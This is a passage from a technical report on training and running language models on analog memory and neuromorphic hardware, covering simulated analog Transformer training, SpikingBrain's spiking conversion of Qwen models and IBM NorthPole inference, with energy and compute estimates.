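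A rule that works in the brain might also fail on current chips because real neurons are more complicated than the chips' artificial ones. Patel and colleagues cite a study in which researchers needed an artificial network with five to eight hidden layers to imitate a single cortical neuron. Much of the complexity comes from the neuron's branches, which process their inputs separately before combining them. If the brain's learning rule depends on these branches, it won't work on a chip whose neurons only add up their inputs.

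## Training in analog memory: a simulated 123-million-parameter Transformer

An analog memory array can multiply by a weight matrix in one direction and by its transpose in the other, so it can run backpropagation without a second, transposed copy of the weights. In *Making Analog Training Scale*, Wu, Gokmen and colleagues (2026) trained Transformers with up to 123.6 million parameters on simulated arrays of this kind, and the loss fell with model size almost as fast as in digital training. Among the networks they surveyed, the largest trained on physical analog memory has about 205,000 weights.

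### One array, two products

Take an array with two input wires, two output wires and a memory device at each of the four crossings. The devices on output wire A have conductances of 2 and 1 microsiemens, and those on output wire B have 3 and 4. The chip applies 0.1 volts to the first input wire and 0.2 volts to the second. Multiplying each conductance by its voltage and adding up the results (Ohm's and Kirchhoff's laws) gives the output currents:

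- Wire A carries 2 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.2 = 0.4 microamperes.
- Wire B carries 3 × 0.1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.1 microamperes.

For the backward pass, the chip applies the errors as voltages to the output wires and measures the currents on the input wires. If the errors are 0.1 volts on A and −0.1 volts on B, the first input wire carries 2 × 0.1 − 3 × 0.1 = −0.1 microamperes, and the second carries 1 × 0.1 − 4 × 0.1 = −0.3 microamperes. These currents are the product of the transposed weight matrix and the errors. The Loihi circuit needed extra copies of its weights to calculate this product.

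A conductance can't be negative, so designers represent each weight as the difference between two conductances, either from a pair of devices or from one device and a reference.

*Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators* (Karfakis and Gupta, 2026) cites projections that analog arrays could run models with 40 to 140 times the energy efficiency of an Nvidia A100 GPU. The advantage would probably be smaller in training, because GPUs waste less energy moving data during training, while an analog array must still convert every token's inputs to voltages and the outputs back to numbers.

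### Changing a weight with pulses

Short electrical pulses raise or lower a device's conductance, and an array of devices can use these pulses to calculate the weight gradient and apply it at the same time. *In-memory Training on Analog Devices with Limited Conductance States* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes how the chip sends random pulses along each input wire, more often for larger inputs, and along each output wire, more often for larger errors. A device's conductance changes only when pulses arrive on both its wires at once.

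Suppose the input wire has a pulse in 30 percent of time slots and the output wire in 20 percent. Over 100 slots, the pulses coincide about six times, so the weight moves about six steps. Doubling the input or the error doubles the expected change, as the gradient requires. All the weights change together, and the chip never has to store the gradient. A layer with 10,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs needs 20,000 streams of pulses instead of 100 million separate multiplications.

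Real devices don't follow these instructions exactly, partly because their conductance changes in coarse steps. Li and colleagues report that training usually needs at least 8-bit resolution, or 256 conductance levels, while resistive memory (ReRAM), one of the easiest types to manufacture, typically offers about 16. If 16 levels cover weights from −1 to 1, each step is about 0.125. An intended update of 0.001 then produces a full step about once in 125 attempts and no change otherwise, which is correct on average but very noisy. In their simulations, a small digit-recognition network failed to train with 20 or fewer levels.

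Upward and downward pulses also have unequal effects, because a pulse changes the weight less as the weight nears the end of the range it is moving towards. For example, an upward pulse might add 0.01 × (1 − w) to a weight w, and a downward pulse might subtract 0.01 × (1 + w). At w = 0.5, the upward pulse adds 0.005 and the downward pulse subtracts 0.015, so a pair that should cancel lowers the weight by about 0.01. Further pairs move the weight towards 0, the device's symmetric point, where the two steps are equal.

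Even when a weight has its best value, some training examples push it up and others push it down. On an analog device these updates don't fully cancel, so the weight drifts away from that value. Digital training can reduce the noise from opposing updates with a smaller learning rate, but on an analog array a smaller learning rate slows useful learning as much as it slows the drift. Li and colleagues prove that, with a single array, some error remains however long training continues.

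The symmetric point also differs from device to device. *Dynamic Symmetric Point Tracking* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulation in which finding the average symmetric point across an array to within 1 percent took more than 2,000 pulses per device. Calibrating higher-resolution devices, which have finer steps, took even more pulses.

The converters at the edges of the array also add errors because they have a limited number of levels. If their range is too wide, the levels are too far apart to represent small signals accurately, and if it is too narrow, large signals are cut off.

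Finally, IBM Research's *New algorithms open possibilities for training AI models on analog chips* warns that changing a device's state trillions of times would degrade it. A dense model in the reference run would process 83 trillion tokens, so pulsing the array after every token could change each device's state trillions of times. Adding up the gradients of each batch first would reduce this to about 1.7 million updates, assuming batches of 50 million tokens.

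### Why inference is easier

For inference, engineers can write each weight carefully once. They send a pulse, read the conductance and repeat until it is close enough to the target, a procedure that *Hardware implementation of memristor-based artificial neural networks* calls write-verify. They can also adapt a trained model to the remaining errors.

Karfakis and Gupta simulated Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter language model, running on ReRAM arrays one day after programming. Its accuracy fell from 74.4 to 27.0 percent. They then subtracted the average from each layer's inputs and mixed the weights mathematically to spread out large values. Ordinary digital circuits reversed these changes after the analog multiplication. Accuracy recovered to 72.2 percent without retraining.

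During training, the weights and signals keep changing, so a correction that suits one batch may not suit a later one. Verifying every weight after every update would take too much time and energy. Errors also affect later updates, because the next forward and backward passes use the imperfect weights.

This feedback partly corrects random errors. If a pulse moves a weight too far, the next gradient is computed from the weight's actual value and can push it back. The feedback doesn't correct the pull towards the symmetric point, because that pull returns with every noisy update.

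### From Tiki-Taka to mixed precision

In 2020, Tayfun Gokmen and Wilfried Haensch of IBM published a remedy called Tiki-Taka, which collects gradients in a second array and periodically transfers them to the main array. The second array stays near its symmetric point, where opposite pulses nearly cancel, and the main array receives fewer noisy updates. Later versions filter the transferred signal or regularly reverse its sign, so that a constant offset in the second array averages out.

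IBM Research reports that two of these versions greatly reduced errors in simulations while keeping the weight updates entirely in memory. But larger networks still performed worse than with digital training, and Gokmen said, "We still don't understand why we have that gap."

Residual learning uses additional arrays to correct what the first one gets wrong. Li and colleagues extend it to several arrays and add their weights with decreasing importance:

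W = W₀ + γW₁ + γ²W₂ + …

γ is a number between 0 and 1. With 16 levels per device and γ = 1/16, the arrays work like base-16 digits, so two can represent 256 values and three can represent 4,096. Each finer array is trained to correct the error left by the coarser ones while they stay fixed. In theory, the remaining error shrinks exponentially with the number of arrays. The method beat earlier analog methods in simulated image recognition. Each added array requires at least one more device per weight.

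Xiao and colleagues combine residual learning with an estimate of the symmetric point that improves during training, which avoids the long calibration beforehand. They prove that the method converges as fast as ordinary gradient descent, but only for a bowl-shaped loss with a single minimum, which large neural networks don't have.

Mixed-precision training does only the forward and backward multiplications in the memory arrays. Digital circuits calculate the weight gradients and determine when to send pulses. Xiao and colleagues object that this loses some of the energy savings and speed that make analog hardware attractive. Wu and colleagues accept that loss because they consider precise gradients essential.

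### The simulated Transformer

Their main argument for digital gradients is that the contributions from different tokens mostly cancel. If two contributions to a weight's gradient are +10.0 and −9.9, the correct sum is 0.1. The 8-bit floating-point format they tested has steps of 1 between 8 and 16, so it rounds −9.9 to −10, an error of about 1 percent, and the sum becomes 0, which erases the update.

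Unequal pulses can do even more harm. If downward pulses are 2 percent stronger than upward ones, an array that applies both contributions changes the weight by 10.0 − 10.1 = −0.1, in the wrong direction. Wu and colleagues measure this risk by dividing the sum of the absolute contributions by the absolute value of their total. For the intended contributions of 10.0 and −9.9, the ratio is 19.9 ÷ 0.1 = 199. In a digital test on a small Transformer, 8-bit weights or activations hardly affected the final loss, but 8-bit gradients severely damaged training.

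Their method handles each batch as follows:

1. The arrays multiply by the weights in the forward pass and by the transposed weights in the backward pass.
2. Digital circuits calculate the weight gradients, add them up over the batch and run AdamW, a variant of Adam.
3. A digital buffer adds the resulting change to whatever remains from earlier batches.
4. When the total for a weight reaches at least one conductance step, the controller sends the corresponding number of pulses and keeps the remainder.

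If one step is 0.002 and each batch adds 0.0006 to the buffer, the controller sends no pulse for the first three batches. After the fourth, the buffer holds 0.0024, so the controller sends one pulse and leaves 0.0004 in the buffer. It doesn't check whether the pulse had the intended effect.

Wu and colleagues made two other important changes. They separated the size of a weight in the model from the conductance that represents it, so that weights in wide layers wouldn't be too small for the devices. They also scaled each input so its largest value filled the converter's range, and repeated the multiplication with a smaller input if the output was too large to measure.

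The five models had 6.8, 16.0, 29.9, 50.9 and 123.6 million parameters, and each was trained on about 20 tokens of web text per parameter. The simulated devices were lithium-based electrochemical memory (ECRAM) with about 1,000 levels, modeled on measurements of real devices. The table shows the losses for the three smallest models.

| Parameters | Earlier mixed-precision method | New analog method | Digital training | New analog loss ÷ digital loss |
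|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.8 million | 10.77 | 6.61 | 6.35 | 1.04 |
| 16.0 million | 10.85 | 5.62 | 5.30 | 1.06 |
| 29.9 million | 10.83 | 4.87 | 4.55 | 1.07 |

Guessing evenly among the 50,257 possible tokens would give a loss of 10.82, so the earlier method learned almost nothing. The new method works, but digital training was better at all five sizes. According to the fitted curves, the 29.9-million-parameter analog run would need about 1.8 times as much computation to match its digital counterpart.

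The loss also depends on the type of memory. In smaller tests on Shakespeare's text, an eight-layer model reached a loss of 1.84 with digital training and 1.86 with lithium ECRAM, but 2.27 with one type of ReRAM and 2.79 with phase-change memory, the material in IBM's HERMES chip. The main result depends on ECRAM, which Li and colleagues say is difficult to manufacture alongside ordinary chip circuits and uses unstable materials.

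Wu and colleagues don't claim that their system would save energy. They simulated 16-bit input converters and 9-bit output converters without counting the power, space or time these would need. Lower-precision converters would use fewer resources, but in a small test, cutting the output converters to 4 bits raised the loss from about 2.3 to 3.5.

Much of the work would stay digital even if analog multiplication took no time or energy. Digital hardware would still compute the weight gradients, which account for a third of the usual training arithmetic, or about 1.7×10^26 FLOP for the reference run. If the buffer uses 32-bit numbers, digital memory would also have to hold the activations and 14 of the 16 TB of training state, while the arrays would hold only the 2 TB of working weights. To do the other two thirds of the arithmetic in 90 days, a developer would need about 680,000 chips as fast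 as HERMES in its low-precision mode.

### Extrapolating to a trillion parameters

Wu and colleagues fitted a power law to the five final losses of each method. The loss was proportional to N^−0.231 for analog training and N^−0.238 for digital training, where N is the number of parameters. The ratio of analog to digital loss therefore grows as N^0.007. A trillion parameters is about 8,100 times the size of the largest model, and 8,100^0.007 is 1.065. The analog loss would therefore rise by 6 to 7 percent relative to the digital loss, on top of the gap at 123.6 million parameters.

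A penalty of that size might be acceptable if analog hardware were much cheaper to run, but five data points are too few to establish its size. The models differ in size by a factor of only 18, and each result comes from a single training run. If the largest analog model's loss had been 2.4 percent lower, the two exponents would be equal, and if it had been 2.4 percent higher, the extra penalty at a trillion parameters would be about 13 percent. In the table above, the ratio between the losses grows more than twice as fast as the fitted exponents imply.

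The fit also assumes that the loss can fall towards zero. If the digital curve continued to a trillion parameters, the loss would be about 0.4, so the model would typically give the correct next token a probability of 67 percent. That is almost certainly too optimistic, because many passages have several reasonable continuations. A realistic curve would level off, and the exponents fitted to small models would no longer describe it. Wu and colleagues call the fits preliminary and use them mainly to choose the next model size.

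New hardware problems could also appear at larger sizes. The simulation put each weight matrix on a single array, whatever its size. Real arrays are limited in size, so a chip has to split a large matrix across several arrays and convert each part's output separately, which adds errors. The largest simulated run made about 5,000 updates, compared with the 1.7 million estimated above for the reference run. It used roughly 1.8×10^18 FLOP, about 270 million times less than the reference run.

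### Training on physical devices

Wu and colleagues also surveyed earlier work, counting only networks that kept every layer's weights in analog memory. The largest physical network they found, from a 2018 experiment by Stefano Ambrogio and colleagues, had about 205,000 weights, similar to the digit-recognition network on Loihi. The largest simulated Transformer has about 600 times as many weights as Ambrogio's network, and the reference model has almost five million times as many.

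In the survey, the record size for a physical network hasn't increased since 2018, while simulated networks have become hundreds of times larger. Most of the physical networks have fewer than 10,000 weights. The largest one on ECRAM, the type of memory in the simulated Transformers, has 60 weights, and ordinary software calculated its gradients.

Small experiments show that training can compensate for faulty devices. *Efficient and self-adaptive in-situ learning in multilayer memristor neural networks* (2018) describes a physical network with about 8,200 weights that adapted to its hardware's imperfections as it learned. A network trained on other hardware would need separate corrections for those imperfections.

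A more recent experiment avoids the mismatch between upward and downward pulses by using only downward ones. In *Forward-only learning in memristor arrays with month-scale stability*, Renaudineau, Diallo and colleagues (2026) represent each weight as the difference between the conductances of two ReRAM devices. They lower the weight by reducing the first device's conductance and raise it by reducing the second's. Each update is a single pulse of less than one volt, and they don't try to reach an exact value.

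Researchers used up to 8,064 analog memory devices to distinguish four species of bear in photographs. A conventional network, already trained on ordinary hardware, first reduced each photograph to 32 numbers. Two versions of forward-forward learning, which needs no backward pass, reached 89.5 and 89.6 percent accuracy, compared with 90.0 percent for backpropagation on the same devices. Physical pulses adjusted the devices, but software did the multiplications using the measured conductances. In a simpler one-layer test, the chip also did the multiplications while software calculated the gradients, and accuracy averaged 69.5 percent.

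The updates used 1/460 as much energy as repeatedly writing and checking each device. Training the array took 46 percent more energy than inference, whereas training on Loihi took about 240 times as much dynamic energy as inference. Four test devices still worked after 1.5 million pulses each, close to the estimated number of updates in the reference run. But the devices could take only a limited number of pulses in one direction, so the researchers had to reset them after every 5,000 pulses. In a large model, the controller would have to restore the weights after each reset.

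The optical device in *Streamlined optical training of large-scale modern deep learning architectures* helped train models with more than a billion parameters, but conventional electronics stored the weights. Training a 1.07-billion-parameter language model this way took about 20 hours, compared with two hours for ordinary backpropagation.

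## Training on GPUs and converting for neuromorphic chips: SpikingBrain

SpikingBrain-7B and SpikingBrain-76B are spiking language models much larger than NeuronSpark. A team led by the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation built them from Qwen2.5-7B, a Transformer that Alibaba had already trained and released with open weights. The team modified the model on GPUs and then converted its internal signals to spikes. For the 7B model, this took about 120 times less computation than the original training.

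Pan, Feng and colleagues published both models in *SpikingBrain* in September 2025. They trained them on hundreds of C550 GPUs from the Chinese company MetaX, each with 64 GB of memory and speeds close to those of Nvidia's older A100. Readers often mistake this for training on neuromorphic hardware, perhaps because the chips are unfamiliar. Training the 7B model used 23.4 percent of the MetaX chips' theoretical speed, compared with 25.8 percent on Nvidia A800s. The team claims only the first large-scale training of brain-inspired language models on a non-Nvidia platform.

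Conversion itself was not new. *SpikeLLM* (2025) had already described spiking versions of language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

### Replacing the attention

In an ordinary Transformer, attention computes three lists of numbers for each token: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query with the keys of all earlier tokens and uses the results to take a weighted average of their values. This gets slow for long texts, and the machine has to keep every earlier key and value in memory.

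SpikingBrain-7B alternates between two cheaper kinds of attention. In half of the layers, each token looks back over a window of only about 4,000 tokens. The other half use linear attention, which summarizes all the earlier text in a matrix S of fixed size. With q, k and v as the query, key and value of the current token, the basic form is

S[t] = S[t−1] + k[t]ᵀ·v[t]

output[t] = q[t]·S[t]

SpikingBrain-7B also multiplies the old S by learned factors, so the influence of earlier text can fade. Memory use no longer grows with the length of the text, which would help on chips that have little memory close to their computing circuits.

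Both kinds of attention need queries, keys and values, so the team could copy the matrices that produce them from Qwen. But the new layers only approximate the old ones, so the model needed further training. It trained on 100 billion tokens in texts of about 8,000 tokens, then went through two rounds of 20 to 30 billion tokens in texts of up to 128,000. The total was about 150 billion tokens, and ordinary backpropagation updated all the weights.

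The team built the 76B model from the same 7B Qwen model. They copied the feed-forward part of most layers into 16 "experts" and added a shared expert. For each token, the model uses the shared expert and one of the 16 copies, so only 12 billion of its 76 billion parameters are active. Most of the parameters began as duplicates of Qwen's, and the copies diverged during training.

### One activation as a spike train

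The team added spikes to the pretrained models afterwards. An activation x, one of the numbers that enter a layer, first becomes a whole number called the spike count:

θ = (average size of the layer's activations) / k

count = x/θ, rounded to the nearest whole number

The setting k is 3 by default. A higher value gives more spikes and usually better accuracy. If the activations have an average size of 0.6, ignoring their signs, the threshold θ is 0.2. An activation of 1.03 then goes through these steps:

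1. Dividing by the threshold gives 1.03 / 0.2 = 5.15, which rounds to a count of 5.
2. In binary, 5 is 101, or 4 + 1. The spike train therefore has a spike worth 1 in the first step, nothing in the second, and a spike worth 4 in the third.
3. Suppose the activation meets a weight of 0.30, stored as the 8-bit integer 30. The chip adds 30 at the first step and does nothing at the second. At the third, it shifts 30 by two binary places to get 120 and adds that. The total is 150.
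4. Multiplying by the two scales gives 150 × 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.300. The exact product is 1.03 × 0.30 = 0.309.

A negative activation produces negative spikes. An activation of 0.05 rounds to a count of 0 and produces no spikes, so the chip can skip that activation's weights. The team also considered using one spike for each unit of the count, but a count of 5 would then take five steps, and a large count could take hundreds.

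A GPU can multiply 5 by 30 directly and get the same 150, so accuracy tests on GPUs should carry over to any chip that follows the scheme exactly. Little of the spiking neuron remains, because the spike train is a binary number sent one digit at a time and the neuron carries no potential over from one token to the next. The coding applies only to multiplications by weight matrices. Other operations, such as comparing queries with keys, still need ordinary arithmetic.

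The papers report that 69.15 percent of the steps in SpikingBrain-7B contain no spike. This doesn't reduce the chip's work by 69 percent, because each activation has at least three steps and produces 1.13 spikes on average. (With exactly three steps, 1.13 spikes would leave 62 percent of the steps empty, so the two figures apparently treat large activations differently.) Each spike requires one addition per weight, whereas a conventional chip does one multiplication and one addition per weight for the whole activation. Any saving in arithmetic therefore has to come from additions using less energy than multiplications.

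### Why the neurons have no dynamics

Pan and colleagues considered more realistic neurons and rejected them. The Hodgkin–Huxley model describes the flow of ions through a neuron's membrane with several differential equations, which would take far too much computation in a large language model. The simpler leaky integrate-and-fire neuron had three drawbacks:

- Its leak and reset make training more complex and less stable.
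- In a pretrained model, they make it harder to reproduce the original activations.
- A fixed threshold leaves some neurons silent and others firing too often.

SpikingBrain's neurons have no leak, and their threshold adapts to the size of the activations. The single rounding operation above replaces all the time steps, and a GPU can perform it for many tokens at once. If the developer trains with spikes, the backward pass ignores the rounding, which is a crude form of surrogate gradient.

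A more general reason, according to Pan, Zhuang and colleagues in *SpikingBrain2.0* (April 2026), is that large models need enough parallel work to suit GPUs and enough precision to train stably, and conventional spiking neurons provide neither. NeuronSpark's poor use of its GPUs supports this view. The needs of GPU training thus shaped SpikingBrain's neurons, even though the spikes are meant for other hardware.

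### The computation behind the capability

By the usual rule of six FLOP per parameter per token, the 150 billion tokens of further training took about 6×10^21 FLOP. Pan and colleagues list 18 trillion training tokens for Qwen2.5, which gives about 120 times as much computation:

| Stage | Data | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Original training of Qwen2.5-7B | 18 trillion tokens | 7.6×10^23 FLOP |
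| Further training with the new attention | 150 billion tokens | 6.3×10^21 FLOP |
| Fitting the spike coding | 128 text samples | 1.5 hours on one GPU |

The team says it needed less than 2 percent of the usual training data, taking 10 trillion tokens as a typical run. It used 0.8 percent as much data as Qwen, which was trained on 18 trillion tokens. Recomputing activations to save memory may have increased the computation actually performed by up to a third. The 76B model took about 1.2×10^22 FLOP by the same rule, counting only the parameters active for each token.

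These savings were possible only because Alibaba had already paid for the original training. For SpikingBrain 2.0, the team replaced the attention in Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, which produced a 5B model. At first, the new model's loss was above 10, close to what random guessing would give. The team then used distillation, training it to imitate the original model's outputs and internal signals. After 3 billion tokens, it had regained 96 percent of the original's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. It recovered so quickly because most of what Qwen had learned was still in the weights. NeuronSpark, which was trained from scratch, scored only slightly above guessing after 2.1 billion tokens.

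The team also replaced the attention in one layer at a time, tested each result, and used a milder replacement, closer to the original, wherever the scores fell sharply. Together with better data and distillation, this cut the further training from 150 billion tokens to 14 billion. Converting the language model, including later training to follow instructions and reason, took 4,656 A100 hours. A second version that also accepts images took 1,977. The total of 6,633 hours is about 1/37,000 of Epoch AI's estimate of the H100 hours used for Grok 4, and an A100 is slower than an H100.

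Conversion might also be cheap for a frontier model. Training the reference model on another 150 billion tokens would take 9×10^23 FLOP, or about 0.2 percent of the reference run, and would cost about $900,000 at the speed and price implied by Epoch AI's figures for Grok 4. The number of tokens is a guess, because nobody has converted a model of that size this way. The developer would still need a GPU cluster large enough to hold 16 TB of training state.

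Conversion takes little enough computation that raw speed would not rule out neuromorphic hardware. Hala Point could perform the 6.3×10^21 operations in under four days at its advertised peak, or in about 96 days at the rate that excludes skipped work. But the conversion used backpropagation through all the weights, so the obstacles to running backpropagation on neuromorphic chips would remain.

### Quality compared with the parent models

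SpikingBrain-7B scored 65.8 on MMLU before the team added spikes, compared with 74.2 for its base model, Qwen2.5-7B. Random guessing would score 25, so SpikingBrain-7B kept 83 percent of its base model's advantage over guessing. SpikingBrain-76B did better, but it still scored slightly below its much smaller base model on all five tests the team reported for the pretrained models.

For SpikingBrain 2.0, the team reports recovering over 95 percent of Qwen3-4B's average performance. The main comparison is with the base version of Qwen3-4B, which averages 69.6, whereas the team actually converted an instruction-tuned version that averages 74.1. Compared with that version, SpikingBrain 2.0 retains 89 percent. The losses are concentrated in reasoning and long texts:

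| Test | What it tests | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | SpikingBrain 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | Common sense | 64.2 | 66.4 |
| MMLU | Academic knowledge | 72.5 | 69.0 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 88.0 | 81.2 |
| BBH | Difficult reasoning tasks | 80.1 | 65.9 |
| RULER-32k | Retrieving information from long texts | 85.6 | 50.9 |
| Average of eight tests | | 74.1 | 66.3 |

These scores are from before the team's own instruction tuning, so SpikingBrain 2.0 is at some disadvantage. But even the version with extra reasoning training got 47 percent on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, while Qwen3-4B-Thinking got 77 percent. The low RULER score matters because faster processing of long texts is the main benefit the team advertises.

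Most of the accuracy loss comes from the new attention. Adding spikes and 8-bit weights lowered SpikingBrain-7B's average on seven tests from 70.0 to 68.8, and a similar change lowered SpikingBrain 2.0's average on eight tests from 63.9 to 63.5. In separate tests of each change on a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the new attention lowered the MMLU score from 61.8 to 56.1, while spikes alone lowered it only to 61.2. A developer who wanted only spikes could keep the original attention and lose little accuracy.

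All these scores come from the developers, and independent tests of either generation are hard to find. The first paper, *SpikingBrain*, passed peer review and appeared in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026. The team has also published code for both generations, which would help other researchers check the results.

### GPU measurements and simulated hardware

Neither paper reports running SpikingBrain on a neuromorphic chip. The main results come from several kinds of evidence:

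| Result | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Test scores, with and without spike coding | Measured with ordinary computation |
| SpikingBrain-7B starts answering a million-token prompt 26.5 times sooner than Qwen2.5 | Measured on H100 GPUs |
| SpikingBrain-7B starts answering over 100 times sooner at four million tokens | Extrapolated from GPU measurements |
| SpikingBrain 2.0 starts answering 10 times sooner than Qwen3 at four million tokens | Measured on H100 GPUs |
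| SpikingBrain-7B uses 97.7 percent less energy for arithmetic than 16-bit computation | Calculated from published figures for single operations |
| A circuit for SpikingBrain 2.0 needs 70.6 percent less area and, at 500 MHz, 46.5 percent less power | Simulated |

The 97.7 percent energy saving depends on spikes and assumes ideal hardware, whereas the faster responses come from the new attention. Pan and colleagues multiply 1.13 spikes by 0.03 picojoules per addition to get 0.034 picojoules, compared with 1.5 for a 16-bit multiplication and addition. Conventional chips can also use 8-bit integers, which need 0.23 picojoules, so 85 percent is a fairer estimate of the saving. SpikingBrain 2.0 codes each activation in seven steps, of which 64.31 percent are empty, leaving about 2.5 spikes per activation. By the same formula, these would take 0.075 picojoules, about a third of the 8-bit figure.

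If the weights come from off-chip memory, saving 0.2 picojoules on the calculation would make almost no difference, because fetching one 8-bit weight takes at least 160 picojoules by Patel and Singh's figures. The team responds that 18.4 percent of SpikingBrain-7B's activations produce no spikes, so a chip could avoid fetching their weights. But memory delivers data in blocks, and the team acknowledges that the chip must fetch a whole block if it needs even one weight in it. Processing several tokens together would reduce the saving further, because the chip could skip a weight only if its input produced no spikes for any of them. If the absence of spikes were independent between tokens, this would happen only 3.4 percent of the time for two tokens. The energy estimate also leaves out the circuits that detect and route spikes.

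The SpikingBrain 2.0 team designed a circuit that multiplies matrices using spike trains and compared it with an ordinary 8-bit design. Software laid out both circuits for a 28-nanometer manufacturing process and simulated their power use with real inputs from the network. At 500 MHz, the spiking circuit used 317 milliwatts and the ordinary one used 593. This is better evidence than the earlier calculation, but it covers only one matrix unit, not a complete chip with memory and communication. The simulated circuit also runs on a clock, whereas the team's case for spikes relies on asynchronous chips that stay idle until a spike arrives.

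A circuit that draws less power can still use more energy per calculation if it is slower, and Pan and colleagues don't report either circuit's speed. The spiking circuit receives each activation in seven consecutive steps. If the ordinary circuit does the same multiplications in a single step, the spiking one would take seven times as long and use about 3.7 times as much energy for the same work. It would still suit a small device with a tight limit on chip area or power, which is the application the team emphasizes.

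## Running language models on neuromorphic chips: NorthPole and Loihi 2

The largest language model with a published speed test on neuromorphic hardware has 8 billion parameters. It ran on 84 IBM NorthPole cards and produced a token every 2.8 milliseconds for each of 28 users. The largest on a spiking chip has 370 million parameters and ran on Intel's Loihi 2. Both models were trained on other hardware. NorthPole is fast because it keeps all the weights in on-chip memory. Storing a frontier model's weights this way would take thousands of chips.

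### Why generating text depends on memory

A language model must finish each token before starting the next, and for each token the chip has to read all the weights the model uses. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 GB at 16 bits per weight. An H100 reads about 3.35 TB per second from its memory, so reading the weights takes 4.8 milliseconds. The 16 billion arithmetic operations for each token take 0.03 milliseconds at the speed that Grok 4's H100s averaged in training. With a single user, the GPU's arithmetic circuits are therefore idle more than 99 percent of the time.

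Patel and Singh describe this limit with a formula called the roofline model:

highest possible speed = the smaller of P and B·I

P is the chip's peak arithmetic speed, B is its memory bandwidth, and I is the number of operations it performs for each byte it fetches. With 16-bit weights, I is 1 for a single user. With 50 users at once, the GPU can reuse each fetched weight for all of them, as it does for the tokens in a training batch, so I rises to 50. If B is 3.35 TB per second and P is 560 trillion operations per second, arithmetic becomes the limit at about 170 users. Reading a prompt is also efficient, because the GPU can process all the prompt's tokens together, reusing each fetched weight.

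Users can share the model's weights, but each needs a separate key-value cache, which stores keys and values from earlier text. The GPU has to reread this cache for every new token, and serving more users at once doesn't make the rereading more efficient. Patel and Singh calculate that the cache of LLaMA-3 8B takes up 0.5 GB for a text of 4,000 tokens and 17.2 GB for one of 128,000, which is more than the model's weights take up.

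NorthPole stores weights on the chip, so it doesn't have to fetch them from external memory. Its 256 cores have 192 MB of memory in total and can read all of it in about 15 microseconds, at a combined 13 TB per second. An H100 takes 24 milliseconds to read its 80 GB once. But NorthPole's memory is about 400 times smaller, so even a modest language model has to be spread over many chips.

### The 2024 test of NorthPole

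Appuswamy, Debole and colleagues ran a 3-billion-parameter model on 16 NorthPole cards in a single server (*Breakthrough low-latency, high-energy-efficiency LLM inference performance using NorthPole*, 2024). Each of the model's 14 layers occupied one card, and the output layer occupied the other two. The cards passed only a short list of numbers from one layer to the next, so the server's ordinary expansion slots were fast enough to connect them. The cards worked on different users' tokens at the same time, as on an assembly line.

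The 16 cards together produced 28,356 tokens per second and drew 672 watts, not counting the server. The table compares this with two of the GPUs tested, an H100 and the low-power L4.

| Hardware | Users served together | Tokens per second per card | Milliseconds per token | Tokens per joule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1 | 406 | 2.46 | 0.58 |
| H100 | 16 | 3,347 | 4.78 | 4.78 |
| L4 | 1 | 108 | 9.26 | 1.50 |
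| L4 | 64 | 1,381 | 46.34 | 19.18 |
| NorthPole, 16 cards | 28 | 1,772 | 0.99 | 42.19 |

In IBM's headline comparison, NorthPole serving 28 users was 72.7 times as energy-efficient as an H100 GPU serving one. With 16 users on the H100, the advantage falls to about 9 times, and against an L4 GPU with 64 users it is 2.2 times. But the L4 takes 47 times as long as NorthPole to deliver each token, so NorthPole's clearest advantage is that it can be both fast and energy-efficient.

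Some details of the test favored NorthPole. It used 4-bit numbers for both weights and activations, whereas the GPUs used 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations because the researchers knew of no suitable GPU software for running both at 4 bits. They also measured the NorthPole cards' power but assumed a fixed power for each GPU at every batch size, which they acknowledge may underestimate the GPUs' efficiency. But the GPUs had the advantage of newer 4- to 7-nanometer manufacturing processes, while IBM makes NorthPole with a 12-nanometer process.

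### The 2025 rack

*A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration* (DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues, 2025) describes a rack with 288 cards in 18 air-cooled servers. The researchers tested it with Granite-3.3-8b-instruct, an openly available IBM model, using 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations. One copy of the model needs 84 cards in six servers. With prompts of about 1,000 tokens, it began answering after 65 milliseconds and generated 10,341 tokens per second across its 28 users.

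The six servers drew 10 kilowatts. The rack's advertised power of 30 kilowatts is an extrapolation to three copies of the model.

DeBole and colleagues give no GPU results for this model, but the 2024 figures allow a rough comparison. If each NorthPole card draws the 50 watts that IBM budgets for it, the cards use about 0.44 joules per token, including the energy used while processing prompts. Scaling the 2024 GPU results up to 8 billion parameters gives 0.56 joules per token for an H100 with 16 users and 0.14 for an L4 with 64. By this estimate, NorthPole no longer uses less energy than the L4 but more, although it is still much faster for each user. The whole NorthPole system, including the servers, uses about 1.05 joules per token.

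The larger model probably used the cards less efficiently because it had too few users to keep them busy. The 2024 setup had 14 groups of users moving through 15 stages, so nearly all the cards were busy at any time. The 8-billion-parameter model has 81 stages, and each of its 28 users can have only one token in progress at a time, so about two thirds of the stages are idle. More users would fill the idle stages, but their key-value caches would not fit. The larger model's higher-precision activations also halve the chip's peak speed.

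### Why NorthPole can't train

NorthPole's designers left out much of what training needs. At 16 bytes per parameter, the chip's core memory could hold the training state of only 12 million parameters. The reference model's training state would fill about 83,000 cards, not counting activations.

The matrix circuits also accept only 8-, 4- and 2-bit integers. Each core has a smaller unit for 16-bit floating-point numbers, but the chip has no native support for the 32-bit running totals that training normally uses. The software loads the weights at startup, and the cards then only receive inputs and pass on outputs. The software has no backward pass and no step that updates the weights. IBM could add external memory and more precise arithmetic, but the chip would then lose much of what distinguishes it from a GPU.

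All training for the 8-billion-parameter test ran on GPUs, including the last stage, which adapted the model to NorthPole's low precision. That stage took up to two weeks on eight H100s and used about 17 billion tokens. As with SpikingBrain, conversion took little compute compared with the original training. Here it also preserved the model's quality, with an average score on 19 tests of 56.8 on NorthPole and 56.4 for the original.

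### A small language model on Loihi 2

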